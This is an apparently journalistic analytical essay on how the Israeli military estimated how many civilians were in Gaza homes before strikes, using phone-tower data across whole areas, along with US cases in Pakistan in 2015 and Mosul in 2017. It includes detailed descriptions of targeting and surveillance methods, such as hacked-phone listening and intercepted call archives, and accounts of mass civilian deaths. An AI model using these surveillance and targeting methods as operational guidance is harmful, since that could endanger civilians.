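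One intelligence source described the calculation to +972 as "a statistical approach to errors". Over thousands of strikes, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out if the military picked houses at random. But it often bombed a house because it believed a militant was inside, for instance after an alert from Where's Daddy?, and a militant's presence makes it more likely that his family is there too. The sector average does not account for this. If families leave together and 80% of them have gone, the average ten-person house holds two people, but a house where one member of the family has just come home probably holds all ten. The difference would not always be this large, because some fighters presumably stayed behind after sending their families south.

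Hours often passed between the estimate and the strike, so even a good estimate could be out of date. The air force was meant to check it again before striking, but Kingsley and colleagues report that it sometimes did not. Rechecking with phone tower data would still have been signal reuse. It could have detected a family returning with a charged phone, but it would have missed the Malakas' relatives for the same reasons as before.

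### Warnings, and no counts to test them

Starting in November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically imprecise assessments, two senior US military officials told Kingsley and colleagues. Meanwhile, Israeli air force analysts were urging colleagues to use drones more. The American account is anonymous and includes no figures for the size of the errors, but it indicates that a close ally told the Israeli military about the problem within weeks of the start of the war.

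The military could have tested the model by comparing, for a sample of strikes, the number of civilians it had expected to kill with the number who died. An error as large as the one at the Malaka house would probably have shown up after a few dozen strikes. But 11 officers involved in target selection said that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians, even when it reviewed a strike. Without those counts, officers could hardly judge how accurate the model was.

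Counting the dead was possible but difficult, because bodies lay under rubble in territory the attacker did not control, and some totals would always have been too low. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023 alone. Its researchers could not test the model themselves because they did not have the military's estimate for each strike.

*Revealed* (Graham-Harrison and Abraham, 2025) reports that a classified military intelligence database listed 8,900 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or "probably dead" in May 2025, when the overall toll stood at 53,000. The named fighters made up about 17% of the dead. The article counts the other 83% as civilians, which is too high if the database was missing some of the fighters who had died. Totals for the whole of Gaza cannot show how many people were in a particular house or how many the military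 had expected to find there.

Israeli officials had disputed the Gaza health ministry's death toll throughout the fighting. In January 2026 they reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000, as Ben Daniel notes. More broadly, Ben Daniel complains that approving strikes one at a time reveals almost nothing about their combined result. A model that consistently underestimates makes this worse, because each strike can look acceptable when it is approved while the unexpected deaths accumulate.

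### "Green" areas in 2025

Israel resumed its bombing in March 2025, ending a two-month ceasefire. Two intelligence sources told +972 that in May the military was still calculating occupancy from phone use across whole areas. It marked an area "green" when it estimated that no more than 20% of the population remained. One of the sources said that the whole area where he was working in Khan Younis, a city in southern Gaza, was marked green, "and it clearly wasn't".

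The two sources said they had noticed the army bombing homes and killing families while recording those homes as empty or nearly empty. In 2023, officers might have said they had no measure of the model's errors. But if these accounts are right, some of the people using the estimates in 2025 knew they were false. Both sources are anonymous, though their description of the calculation closely matches the one that 17 soldiers and officials gave to Kingsley and colleagues.

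On 23 May 2025, an airstrike on the Khan Younis home of Dr. Alaa al-Najjar killed nine of her ten children. Al-Najjar, a paediatrician, had just left for her shift at Nasser Hospital. Her husband, Dr. Hamdi al-Najjar, died of his wounds several days later. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. It had ordered residents to leave weeks earlier, but it would have needed other evidence to know whether this family had gone.

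If the family lived in the same house before the war, the prewar figure would have been at most 11, since the youngest child, a baby of about six months, had not been born. Even at the upper limit for a green area, the formula would have given 11 × 0.20 = 2.2 people, but all ten children were at home. +972 does not report what estimate, if any, officers made for the house, so this calculation does not show that the model contributed to the strike.

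The army also hit at least six schools between early May and early June, killing more than 120 people. +972 learned that three times as many civilians died at one of them as the army had estimated were there. Some people presumably survived, so the true occupancy was more than three times the estimate. The investigation does not name the school or give either number. The formula multiplies the number of prewar residents, and a school used as a shelter has none, so the army must have estimated its occupancy in some other way. Serious underestimates therefore continued into 2025, but the formula may not have caused this one.

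Better estimates would not have prevented every death the sources describe. Several sources told +972 that the mass killing came from lenient rules about civilian harm rather than from mistakes. Abraham and Szor interviewed an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives, with a television on or a baby crying, when he cleared the strike. A more accurate model would have added little to what he already knew. It could have helped where an officer wrongly believed a house was nearly empty and would have cancelled the strike, or sought higher approval, had he known.

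Marta Bo, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, told +972 that relying on such imprecise statistics could violate the duty to take precautions. The argument is stronger for 2025 than for October 2023, because the military had since received repeated warnings and had more than a year to check the estimates.

### What the military has answered

A senior Israeli military source called the measurement of how many civilians had left a building before a strike "very accurate", according to the Wikipedia entry *AI assisted targeting in the Gaza Strip*. When Kingsley and colleagues asked the military about the model, it sent a 700-word statement that did not address their questions. The military wrote that its methods "adhere to the rules of law", but did not explain how the model handled network failures, how it accounted for displaced relatives, or whether anyone had measured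 its errors. The military had not replied to +972 when the outlet published its 2025 investigation.

In a separate response to the Times article, the IDF dismissed criticism based "merely on different figures or outcomes" as superficial and misleading. This argument has some legal force, because the law judges a commander by the information reasonably available before an attack, and a careful estimate can still be wrong. But a military also learns from past outcomes whether its estimates are reliable enough to use in the next attack.

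The film *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, prompted more replies in 2026. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports the military's argument that an interviewee might remember a general, preliminary estimate of the civilians in an area without knowing what precautions officers later chose. That could be true of a sector-wide phone estimate. However, Kingsley and colleagues spoke to more than 25 people who had helped vet, approve or strike targets, so their account does not depend only on staff from the early stages. The military also complained that the film gave no dates or locations for the strikes it described, but the Malaka strike has both.

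Sarit Zehavi, who says she helped to found the IDF's work on warning civilians and tracking evacuations almost 20 years ago, offers a fuller defence in *The Truth Behind the Film "Naza" (Collateral Damage)* (2026). She says a high estimate on a target sheet is a signal to reduce the harm by calling on people to leave, using a more precise weapon or cancelling the strike. Defence officials quoted in Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* say that officers have turned down hundreds of targets, some because the expected harm was disproportionate. These safeguards can work when the estimate is high, but an estimate of three people for a house with 52 inside would give officers little reason to use them.

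*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports two further claims the military made in October 2026. The military said its directives do not allow officers to treat an evacuation warning as permission to disregard civilians who remain. Officers can follow that rule and still overlook a family if the model estimates that almost nobody is left. The military also said it assesses the aftermath of its strikes, including unintended civilian harm, and has reviewed hundreds of incidents as a result. It had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days alone, so even 900 reviews would cover only 6% of that number. Reviews that follow reports of unexpected harm also cannot show how far off a typical estimate was.

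The military's reported results show signs of change. The Yeshiva World's *IDF REVEALS: Civilian Casualty Ratio In Gaza Drops Below 1:1* reports a 2026 military claim that strikes since the latest ceasefire have killed fewer civilians than militants, and cites Channel 13's figure of about 550 militants killed. Better occupancy estimates could have contributed to such a drop in the ratio, but so could slower bombing or different targets. Neither the IDF's first reply to the film, in September 2026, nor the seven points that Ben Kimon reports announced a new way of estimating how many people are in a house.

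## Gaza: the fuller checks that officers used or asked for

Israeli officers had better ways to find out who was in a building than multiplying its prewar population by the neighbourhood's share of working phones. They had used some of these methods in earlier wars, and they used others in this one when they had time. Some methods relied on cameras and others on phones, but how much an officer could learn about the occupants depended little on the type of sensor.

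### Watching a building empty

Kingsley and colleagues found that extensive surveillance of the specific building was common in earlier Gaza campaigns, and that officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt.

The fullest description of such a check comes from an intelligence source in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), who explains how the military used to prepare to bomb "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings in city centres. Officers phoned the residents and told them to leave, aircraft fired warning missiles, and staff checked drone footage to confirm that people were coming out. The evacuation took two to three hours. Planners assumed that no civilians would ever be harmed.

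The warning made the drone much more useful, because a camera can count residents once they come outside. The chance of being seen rises for everyone who can walk, but not for a bedridden man on the ninth floor. Staff also need to know how many people were inside before the warning, because footage of people leaving does not show that everyone has left.

This method suits a target that cannot move. If the target is a man, any warning early enough to empty the house also lets him leave, as Shaldan al-Najjar did in 2014. To strike a militant at home, officers needed a check that nobody in the house would notice.

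The earlier wars also fell short in protecting civilians. In 2014, 606 of the Palestinians who died, about a quarter of the civilian dead, belonged to families whose homes Israel had bombed. The figure does not show whether officers had failed to detect those people or had expected them to die.

### Listening through the handset

Three officers described to Kingsley and colleagues the most rigorous way of assessing civilian risk in the 2023 war. Officers sometimes hacked the target's phone and listened to conversations near it to get a better idea of who was with him. In some cases the phone also gave officers his exact location, the direction he faced, a count of his recent steps and the number of storeys he had gone up.

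The officers returned to a phone they were already tracking, but they collected new information. The microphone can pick up a child, a wife or a neighbour at the door. It can also reveal that the target has lent his phone to his brother, if the people in the room call the man holding it by another name. The count of floors helps show which storey the phone is on.

The earlier worked example began with a 70% chance that other people were in the house, and a phone's position did not change that estimate. Suppose instead that an hour of listening in the evening detects other people in 80% of occupied houses and never in an empty one. Of 100 houses, 70 are occupied, and the officer hears nobody in 14 of those and in all 30 empty ones. Silence therefore lowers the chance that others are inside to 14 in 44, or 32%. Hearing a child's voice would show that someone else was there, unless the voice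 came from a television. At three in the morning, when the family is asleep, the microphone might detect them only 10% of the time. Silence would then lower the estimate only to 68%, which is no more useful than watching the roof with a drone.

Listening can establish a minimum number of occupants but not a total. An officer who hears four voices knows that at least four people are near the phone, but five more may be asleep in the next room. People on other floors are probably out of range. The bomb that killed al-Najjar in 2023 destroyed a three-storey building with five flats, so a microphone in one flat would have picked up only some of the people at risk.

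### Tracing the other residents

As an extra precaution, officers sometimes tried to trace the phones of a building's other known prewar residents. This was laborious and could take more than an hour. Like the sector-wide model, the check used phone data, but it gave information about a single building.

If a trace shows a resident's phone at the house, the resident is probably home. If the phone is in a tent camp in the south, the resident has probably left. If it is off, the officer learns almost nothing but can still count that resident as possibly at home, which the sector model could not do.

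Tracing residents could have corrected one of the model's worst errors, which was to apply a neighbourhood's departure rate to a house where a militant's family had stayed. But tracing depended on an old list of residents. Even if all 16 prewar residents of the Malaka house were still at home and officers had located every one, the officers would have missed the other 36 people inside.

Listening to other calls from the area could reveal newcomers. In The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, an August 2025 investigation, intelligence sources describe how Unit 8200 stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, usually for about a month. One source said that when officers planned a strike on someone in a densely populated area, they examined calls made by people close by. For example, an officer might hear a woman tell her sister that three families had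 moved in downstairs, even if the woman's number wasn't on any list of residents.

It is unclear whether officers searched these calls for that purpose. Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (2025) describes the practice as a way of monitoring potential targets. If so, the officers may have been checking on the wanted man and not his neighbours. The IDF responded that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which does not address what officers listened for.

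Listening through a phone, tracing residents and searching nearby calls all rely on signals intelligence, but any of them could show that a family was home. A drone passing over a shuttered house before dawn may reveal less about who is inside.

### The analysts who wanted more drones

Throughout November and December 2023, Israeli air force analysts urged their colleagues to use drones more to check for civilians. Kingsley and colleagues base this on internal military assessments, according to which little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Such documents are stronger evidence than an anonymous officer's memory, but the published account does not specify how many extra flights the analysts wanted or whether the air force had drones to spare.

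Drone video might well have helped at the Malaka house, which Israel struck on 16 November. Fifty-two people were staying on its two floors, and some of them would have had to go out for food and water. A few hours of daytime video would probably not have revealed all of them, but it could have shown that the house held far more than a handful of people.

The air force's procedure already required it to recheck estimates of civilian presence, but it sometimes skipped this step. Nobody has published how often it skipped the recheck, or whether a recheck had to include new imagery.

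Some officers may not have realised that a check was missing. Five sources told +972 Magazine in 2023 that the target file for a private home listed the number of civilians an attack might kill. Another source said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." This seems to conflict with B.'s account that officers did not really count people in the first week, but both could be true if the files contained numbers that nobody had confirmed. An officer who reads "3" in a file cannot tell whether someone watched the house or estimated the number from phone use.

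### Whether there was time

Seven officials and soldiers told Kingsley and colleagues that officers often lacked the time or resources for sophisticated surveillance, particularly of low-ranking militants early in the war. The number of targets makes this believable. At almost 430 targets a day, watching each one by drone for two hours before a strike would have taken about 860 drone-hours a day, or 36 drones over targets around the clock. This excludes travel and refuelling time, and ground troops also needed drones.

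Waiting also has a military drawback, because a militant who is at home may be in a tunnel an hour later. In October 2023 Israel's leaders believed the country's existence was at stake and feared another invasion, from Lebanon. The military argued in its statement that the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the militants' efforts to hide among civilians affected "the ability to take feasible precautions in strikes".

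The shortage of analysts is a less convincing explanation than the shortage of drones. Spending an hour on phone tracing for each of 430 targets a day would take about 54 eight-hour shifts. Kingsley and colleagues report that hundreds of intelligence officers were working to find targets. The actual workload would have been heavier, since some traces took longer, and many of these officers presumably had other work. Still, the military could probably have traced residents before many more of its strikes on homes.

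The larger objection is that the military chose the pace. In its four previous major operations in Gaza, it had attacked between about 100 and 190 targets a day, according to figures in +972 Magazine. In 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value at that rate. In 2023 it used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, but commanders then widened the definition of a target and used software to find more. Five officers told Kingsley and colleagues that many of the people they worked with were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. A soldier who had worked in the military's targeting division said staff believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

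Many of the early targets could have waited. The military classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days as power targets, buildings that it said contained Hamas headquarters and other assets. People and equipment might have left during a two-hour evacuation, but the building would still have been there. One source told +972 Magazine that the military sometimes bombed when it had located a phone only to within a wide area, "to save time, instead of doing a little more work" to narrow it down. B. told the magazine that the military destroyed four buildings when it knew the target was in one of them.

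The faster pace does not by itself explain the deaths. By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families had each lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the entire 2014 war. The military had attacked two to three times as many targets as in 2014, so losses on this scale were roughly six times as frequent per target. Looser limits on civilian deaths, fewer warnings and crowded houses presumably all contributed, and the figures cannot isolate the effect of weaker checks.

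Software could have given analysts more time for each target. Sylvia argues in the RUSI commentary that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions by combining intelligence into a rigorous picture of a target. The military gave several elite units more time to find small numbers of senior figures, but most intelligence units had very little time to build much longer lists.

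Some precautions were missing for reasons that more time, drones or analysts would not have changed. Middle East Monitor's *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (2026) reports soldiers' accounts of being ordered to strike without evacuating the residents. The aim was to stop a targeted person from escaping, according to the Palestinian Information Center's *From "Naza" to the Bombing Rooms* (2026), an Arabic summary of an investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

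Lack of time is a good reason to skip a fuller check when a rocket crew is about to fire, or when intelligence has just found a commander after weeks of searching. It is a poor one when the target is a junior militant asleep in a house with no military activity, since officers could have tried again another night. Under Article 57, feasibility depends on the means available. An intelligence officer on a night shift could not use a drone that had been sent elsewhere, but the commanders who set the pace of strikes had more choice.

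The argument also weakened as the bombing slowed. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023, but fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. If haste had been the only reason for estimating occupancy from phone use across whole areas, the practice should have become less common. Intelligence sources said Israel was still using it in May 2025, though by then heavy bombing had resumed after a ceasefire.

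### Calling the target

In October 2026 the London-based newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Israeli intelligence officers had been phoning men in Gaza before striking them, telling them to leave their families or risk their relatives dying too. *Israel gives Gaza terrorists choice between dying alone or with family* (Levinsohn, 2026) cites Palestinian sources who counted at least five such cases in three months. In the latest, an officer of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, reportedly called Muhammad al-Bayouk at a shelter for displaced people in Khan Younis. Al-Bayouk went up to a roof alone, where a drone killed him. Some relatives, including a cousin who was present, confirmed the account, but nobody has independently verified it.

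If the reports are accurate, the callers believed that civilians were with the target, so in these cases the military had a warning that a family was at risk. The call does not show how many people the officers thought were there, or why they thought so. They might have been watching the shelter, or assumed that a man living in a shelter had his family with him.

Five cases are weak evidence of ordinary practice. The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet accused of using threats against families to isolate Gaza targets* adds that the newspaper understands similar operations took place in the past but could not confirm the recent ones. Asharq Al-Awsat's source said the calls went to lower-level activists, while Israel struck senior leaders even when many civilians would die. On 25 November 2026 an airstrike on a Gaza apartment killed Mohammad Abuelouf, the head of Hamas's internal security service, along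 with his wife and two children, according to the Hamas-run interior ministry and medics cited in *Israeli strike kills Hamas official, his wife and children* (al-Mughrabi, 2026). It came early in the morning, when officers had good reason to expect a family to be home even if nobody had checked.

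## Pakistan 2015 and Mosul 2017: people indoors whom overhead video did not show

Drone video may not reveal people whom phone counts miss, though the Israeli air force analysts who asked for more drone flights in late 2023 expected it to. Before an American strike in Pakistan in 2015, drones watched a compound for hundreds of hours without revealing the two hostages inside. Before another in Mosul in 2017, bad weather kept drones from watching a house where more than a hundred people had taken shelter.

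### Four people expected, six bodies

In January 2015, a CIA strike on a compound in Pakistan's tribal areas, near the Afghan border, killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor whom al-Qaeda had held since 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker kidnapped in 2012. Obama (2015), in *Remarks on the Deaths of Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto*, disclosed the strike that April and took responsibility for it. Intelligence that included hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe that this was an al-Qaeda compound and that no civilians were present.

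Obama's press secretary, Josh Earnest, said the same day that the surveillance had been nearly continuous in the days before the strike (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015*, 2015). He would not give the strike's exact date or the number of dead, or confirm that a drone had fired. A US official told ABC News that the strike took place on 14 January.

The number of dead therefore comes from anonymous officials and local reports. CIA analysts had concluded that the compound held exactly four people just before the strike, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. The drones stayed overhead afterwards, and the analysts watched people remove six bodies. Two officials quoted by West Hawaii Today also described four expected occupants and six bodies. Airwars lists what appears to be the same strike, in the Shawal area of North Waziristan,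 and reports that two missiles set the house on fire and five to seven people died.

This observation was about as fresh as it could be, but it failed because the hostages never came into view. Obama said al-Qaeda had been hiding them, and the official who spoke to ABC News called them "hidden and well concealed". David Rohde, a Reuters reporter, told The World (2015) that the drones' heat sensors had shown only four people, and that analysts now thought the captives might have been in a basement or a tunnel. That was a guess made afterwards, and none of these accounts establishes where in the compound the two men were.

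CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical report on drone technology, points out that heat sensors should have worked best on a winter night in rural Pakistan. Cold makes a warm body stand out more in a courtyard, but not through a roof, so the sensors' failure is less surprising than the report suggests. The four people they detected had presumably spent some time outdoors.

Hundreds of hours of video would almost certainly have shown a wife or child living normally in the compound, which may be why the analysts were so confident. But watching for longer did little to reveal a captive whose guards never let him outside.

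### What "near certainty" required

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set stricter rules for American counterterrorism strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". The administration later clarified that those areas were Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Policy Guidance for targeting and capture*. The stricter rules therefore applied in Pakistan.

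The U.S. rules required near certainty that a lawful target was present and that "non-combatants will not be injured or killed". Officials also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local authorities could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no reasonable alternative remained. The White House's public 2013 summary, *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, adds that men of military age near a target do not automatically count as combatants.

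For a strike on a known individual, the first test covered who he was and whether he was there. The Pakistan strike had no named target. Earnest said repeatedly that the target was the compound, which officials had judged with near certainty to be used by al-Qaeda leaders. US officials told the Post that it was a signature strike, which the CIA bases on patterns of behaviour when it doesn't know whom it is attacking. One of the dead turned out to be Ahmed Farouq, an American leader of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. The administration acknowledged in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* that it had had no information that Farouq was at the site.

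So the assessment was right about the building but wrong about its occupants. Earnest said that, as far as anyone knew, officials had followed the procedures. Analysts had looked for credible intelligence that contradicted their view, and a "red team" of intelligence professionals who had not developed the case had tried to find flaws in it. A red team that reasons independently can catch a bad inference, such as mistaking a guard for a visitor, but if it studies the same video as the first analysts, it cannot see into a basement either.

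Earnest also said it was reasonable to assume that analysts could not have reached near certainty if they had detected a civilian. That rule makes sense only for people whom a drone would probably see.

The 2013 procedures leave the agencies to agree on how to assess near certainty and do not express it as a number. Invented figures can illustrate the hostages' case. If 20 of every 1,000 al-Qaeda compounds hold hidden captives, and a long watch reveals them at one of the 20, then 19 of the 999 compounds where nothing suspicious appeared still have captives inside. The watch has lowered the chance of captives at one of those compounds from 2% to 1.9%.

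An official could fairly call 98% near certainty, and in 50 such strikes one would expect about one mistake of this kind. The deaths of Weinstein and Lo Porto therefore do not prove that anyone ignored the standard. But in this example, nearly all of the confidence comes from the belief that few compounds hold hostages, and almost none comes from the surveillance, which Earnest named as the basis for the assessment.

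The risk was known. Rohde had been held by the Taliban in the tribal areas for seven months and had worried that a drone would kill him. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether the risk officials took included the chance that an al-Qaeda compound would hold Americans. Earnest replied that there were various risks and described the procedures again.

The American Civil Liberties Union said the government "quite literally didn't know who it was killing" and that the standards it announced differed from those it used. Earnest strongly disagreed. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the CIA had not hit the wrong compound or an innocent family, and that demanding more proof could end such operations altogether. Rohde, by contrast, called for an end to signature strikes. Schiff was probably right that more of the same proof was unobtainable, but evidence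 from another source might have been more useful than more video. After the strike, American intercepts of al-Qaeda communications picked up "chatter about Westerners" at the compound. Nobody has shown that the militants talked about their captives before the strike, but intercepting such a conversation could have revealed that the captives were there.

The officials who met Lo Porto's family in 2016 said that staff had followed all procedures and had not known about the hostages, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim’s family* (2016). Both statements can be true, because staff were nearly certain, as the procedures required.

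### Al-Jadida, 17 March 2017

In March 2017, Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service was fighting its way through west Mosul, which the Islamic State (ISIS) had held for almost three years. Its soldiers had been on the same front line in the al-Jadida district for three days. At about 7 a.m. on 17 March they began to advance, and two snipers on the second storey of a house opened fire. The soldiers asked for an airstrike at about 8 a.m., according to Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon*. At 8:24 a coalition aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb, the sixth of 81 weapons engagements in support of the Iraqi force that day.

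According to the US investigation, led by an Air Force brigadier general, the bomb and the explosions it set off killed the two snipers, 101 civilians in the house and four in the building next door. Isler (2017), in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, adds that witnesses and news media placed another 36 people in the house, but that investigators lacked the evidence to establish what had happened to them. He therefore estimates that 101 to 137 people were sheltering there.

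The bomb contained 192 pounds of explosive. The officer who approved the strike expected its effects to stay on the second floor, and a later engineering analysis estimated that it should have damaged no more than 16–20% of the structure. But the whole house collapsed. Isler concluded that ISIS had stored explosives at the rear of the second storey, with a conservatively estimated weight of more than four times the bomb's explosive, or over 768 pounds. The bomb had entered near the front of the roof, but the crater and the worst damage were at the back. Samples from the site also contained nitroglycerin and PETN, an explosive used in detonator cord, and these did not match the bomb's filling.

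Nobody in the coalition knew that families were inside the house. ISIS fighters had been driving people out of their homes, and a well-known neighbour had invited the displaced families into his. Military Times (2017) reported that its walls were up to 31 inches thick and that its basement had a bathroom. Both features made the house a good shelter but also kept people out of sight, since families with a bathroom had less need to go outside.

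In his written summary, Isler says that Iraqi soldiers observed the sector continuously and the house directly, but he does not mention the weather. At a press briefing, he explained that the coalition had none of the full-motion video it would normally use to check for civilians because the weather had been bad for two days before the strike and on the morning itself (Welna, 2017, *Pentagon Reveals Results Of Probe Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike*, for the US broadcaster NPR). The coalition relied instead on the Iraqi soldiers, who could see the back of the house, where the snipers were, but not parts of the north-facing front.

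Three days of watching from one side therefore left the same gap throughout. ISIS fighters had also knocked holes through the walls between houses to move people and weapons without going outside. This hid the fighters from both drones and the soldiers, and may explain how so much explosive arrived unnoticed.

### Disputed deaths and a disputed excuse

Other counts of the dead varied widely. A US military file on the allegation, published by Airwars, lists claims that between 230 and 520 civilians were killed. It also records that the Iraqi military reported 61 dead and blamed ISIS, while Iraqi civil defence workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies. An early civil defence figure was 278, according to Democracy Now!'s *Pentagon Admits U.S. Airstrike in Mosul Killed 105 Iraqi Civilians* (2017). If all 36 people whose fate Isler left open had died, the American total would be 141, close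 to the civil defence count of 137. The higher figures may include people who died in other buildings.

Residents also said, more simply, that airstrikes had killed the civilians. The investigation's physical evidence supports a second explosion, but even if the building held a large store of explosives, the bomb would still matter, because by Isler's own account it set them off. The coalition was also investigating its own strike, and the public received only a summary of the analysis.

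According to Welna, the inquiry treated the episode as a deliberate attempt to draw a strike onto a house full of civilians. The written summary partly supports this. Fighters knew the families were there and had dealings with them, and told the next-door neighbour to get his family out by the morning of 17 March. But Isler writes that the civilians had gone to the house voluntarily. The fighters may have exploited a shelter that already existed, or not cared who was in it.

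The most contestable finding is that the approving officer "could not have predicted" the presence of civilians. Nobody could have deduced from the available intelligence that more than a hundred people were in this house. But coalition surveillance had shown ISIS expelling families from their homes in the district, and those families had to go somewhere. Staff planning the strike compared the location with historical reports of the civilian population, which are a weak guide when residents have just been forced to move. The lack of a sighting should also have counted for little, because there had been no video for two days and the soldiers could not see one side of the house.

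American commanders apparently came to a similar view. One of them told reporters that, in the tenth of Mosul that ISIS still held in May 2017, forces now assumed every house contained civilians. This assumption required no additional drones, and it stopped staff from treating unobserved houses as empty.

### What two clear days might have shown

Even if good weather had allowed drone video on the morning of 17 March, it would probably not have saved the families in Mosul. By then they were behind thick walls, some of them in the basement, and video from eight o'clock would have shown only two snipers and a roof. Video from the previous days would have been useful if people were still arriving then.

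A gathering of a hundred people is much easier to detect while it forms than afterwards. If the families came in 20 separate groups and a drone had a 10% chance of detecting each, it would have had an 88% chance of detecting at least one. That chance would be lower if many of the families came through the holes in the walls.

Coalition drones did record such movements elsewhere. In late March 2017, Brigadier General Rick Uribe, who approved strikes in many parts of Iraq, showed the Los Angeles Times (2017) a recent surveillance video from west Mosul in which militants forced civilians, including children, into a house. An analyst who had seen that footage would have known the house was occupied even when nobody was visible.

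In Pakistan, the CIA had the days of video that the coalition lacked in Mosul, but its count still missed the two hostages. They may have entered before the surveillance began or stayed out of view. More hours of video would not have revealed them. In Mosul, two more days of video over al-Jadida might well have prompted someone to ask who was in the house, but the soldiers under fire could not have waited that long. They could have asked for another weapon or another way of dealing with the snipers, but the approving officer had no reason to think that the choice mattered so much.

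### The casualty files

Two strikes are too few to tell how often people indoors go unseen. The largest body of evidence is in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation. The newspaper used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential US assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

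Khan looked for causes across all 216 and then compared the files with evidence from the ground. Between late 2016 and June 2021, the Times visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, reporters found both the exact point of impact and surviving witnesses. They examined wreckage and checked names against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

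A failure to detect civilians, or to understand that they were there, played a part in about a fifth of the credible cases in the files, or roughly 43. On the ground, Khan found this failure in 37% of the credible cases, which would be 13 of the 35. It accounted for nearly three quarters of all civilian deaths and injuries at the sites the Times visited.

These figures cover everyone whom the military failed to detect, including people under trees, awnings and tarpaulins, and Khan does not give a separate figure for people indoors. A few very deadly strikes can also largely determine any figure given as a share of casualties. At Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, the Times counted more than 120 dead from one night in July 2016. Every evening for a month, about 200 villagers had walked to four houses on the edge of the hamlet to escape the fighting. A task force watched what it took to be fighters assembling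 there, concluded that no civilians were present, and bombed before 3 a.m. The military later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died.

Residents of Tokhar said that drones had flown over them for weeks, which reassured them because the coalition must know they were there. If they were right, the drones had many chances to record 200 people on their evening walk. By the time of the strike, those people were asleep indoors. Khan found that families in many of the deadliest strikes had also crowded together in one house for safety, although some military files stated that people leave their homes when they hear aircraft. An analyst who believed those files would take an empty street as a sign that no civilians were nearby.

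The video was often short, and analysts sometimes decided that an area was free of civilians after scanning it for as little as 11 seconds. Before strikes on two supposed ISIS headquarters in the Syrian city of Tabqa in March 2017, they had one minute of video of one building and less than two minutes of the other. The intelligence on each building came from a single report that was months old. At least ten civilians died in the strikes on the city. Drones were in short supply, particularly during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

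In the week before a February 2017 strike at a hospital in Mosul, analysts studied still images of children there and decided that striking at night would avoid endangering them. The strike killed four civilians and injured six. The images were evidence that children used the site by day, but nobody seems to have had comparable evidence that they left at night.

Video did prevent some harm to people in the open. Before a strike on a mortar position in Mosul in March 2017, operators twice called off the release because civilians had come into view. After they decided a third time to release the weapon, a man pushing a cart entered the area, and shrapnel killed him. More than half of the credible cases involved someone who walked or drove into the frame after the weapon had left the aircraft, but these deaths made up only 10% of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged. People whom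 the video did not show at all were more likely to die in large numbers.

The files also cannot provide a failure rate for pre-strike video. American forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, but the files cover strikes that led to an allegation and leave out the thousands that did not. They also leave out cases where a drone spotted a child and nobody bombed the house. Khan's percentages show only how often undetected people were a factor in the known failures.

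The true number of such failures is probably higher than the files suggest, because the military often relied on video to check what its video had shown. In US Central Command's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation CJTF 1521* (2022), on a May 2017 strike in Mosul, reviewers went through the crew's chat log, which recorded six men entering the building, at least three of them armed, and did not mention any civilian activity that would have suggested non-combatants were present. The log is reasonable evidence about the six men but much weaker evidence that nobody was already inside, since the crew had first seen the building with no one moving around it.

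Video taken after a strike can also fail to show civilian casualties. On 6 January 2017, a strike on a supposed ISIS headquarters in east Mosul killed 16 people in three civilian homes. The military rejected the report of civilian deaths after reviewing 82 seconds of video that showed no dead or injured civilians. It acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries by the Times. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited a strike site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice.

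### The military's reply

Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for US Central Command, told the Times that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world", because information is incomplete or people misinterpret it. He said that enemy fighters lived among civilians and often used them as human shields, and that crews facing a credible threat "do not have the luxury of time". He added that investigators might be unable to reach a site in hostile territory. He acknowledged that the military's counts did not always match those of outside groups, but said this did not make its efforts any less sincere.

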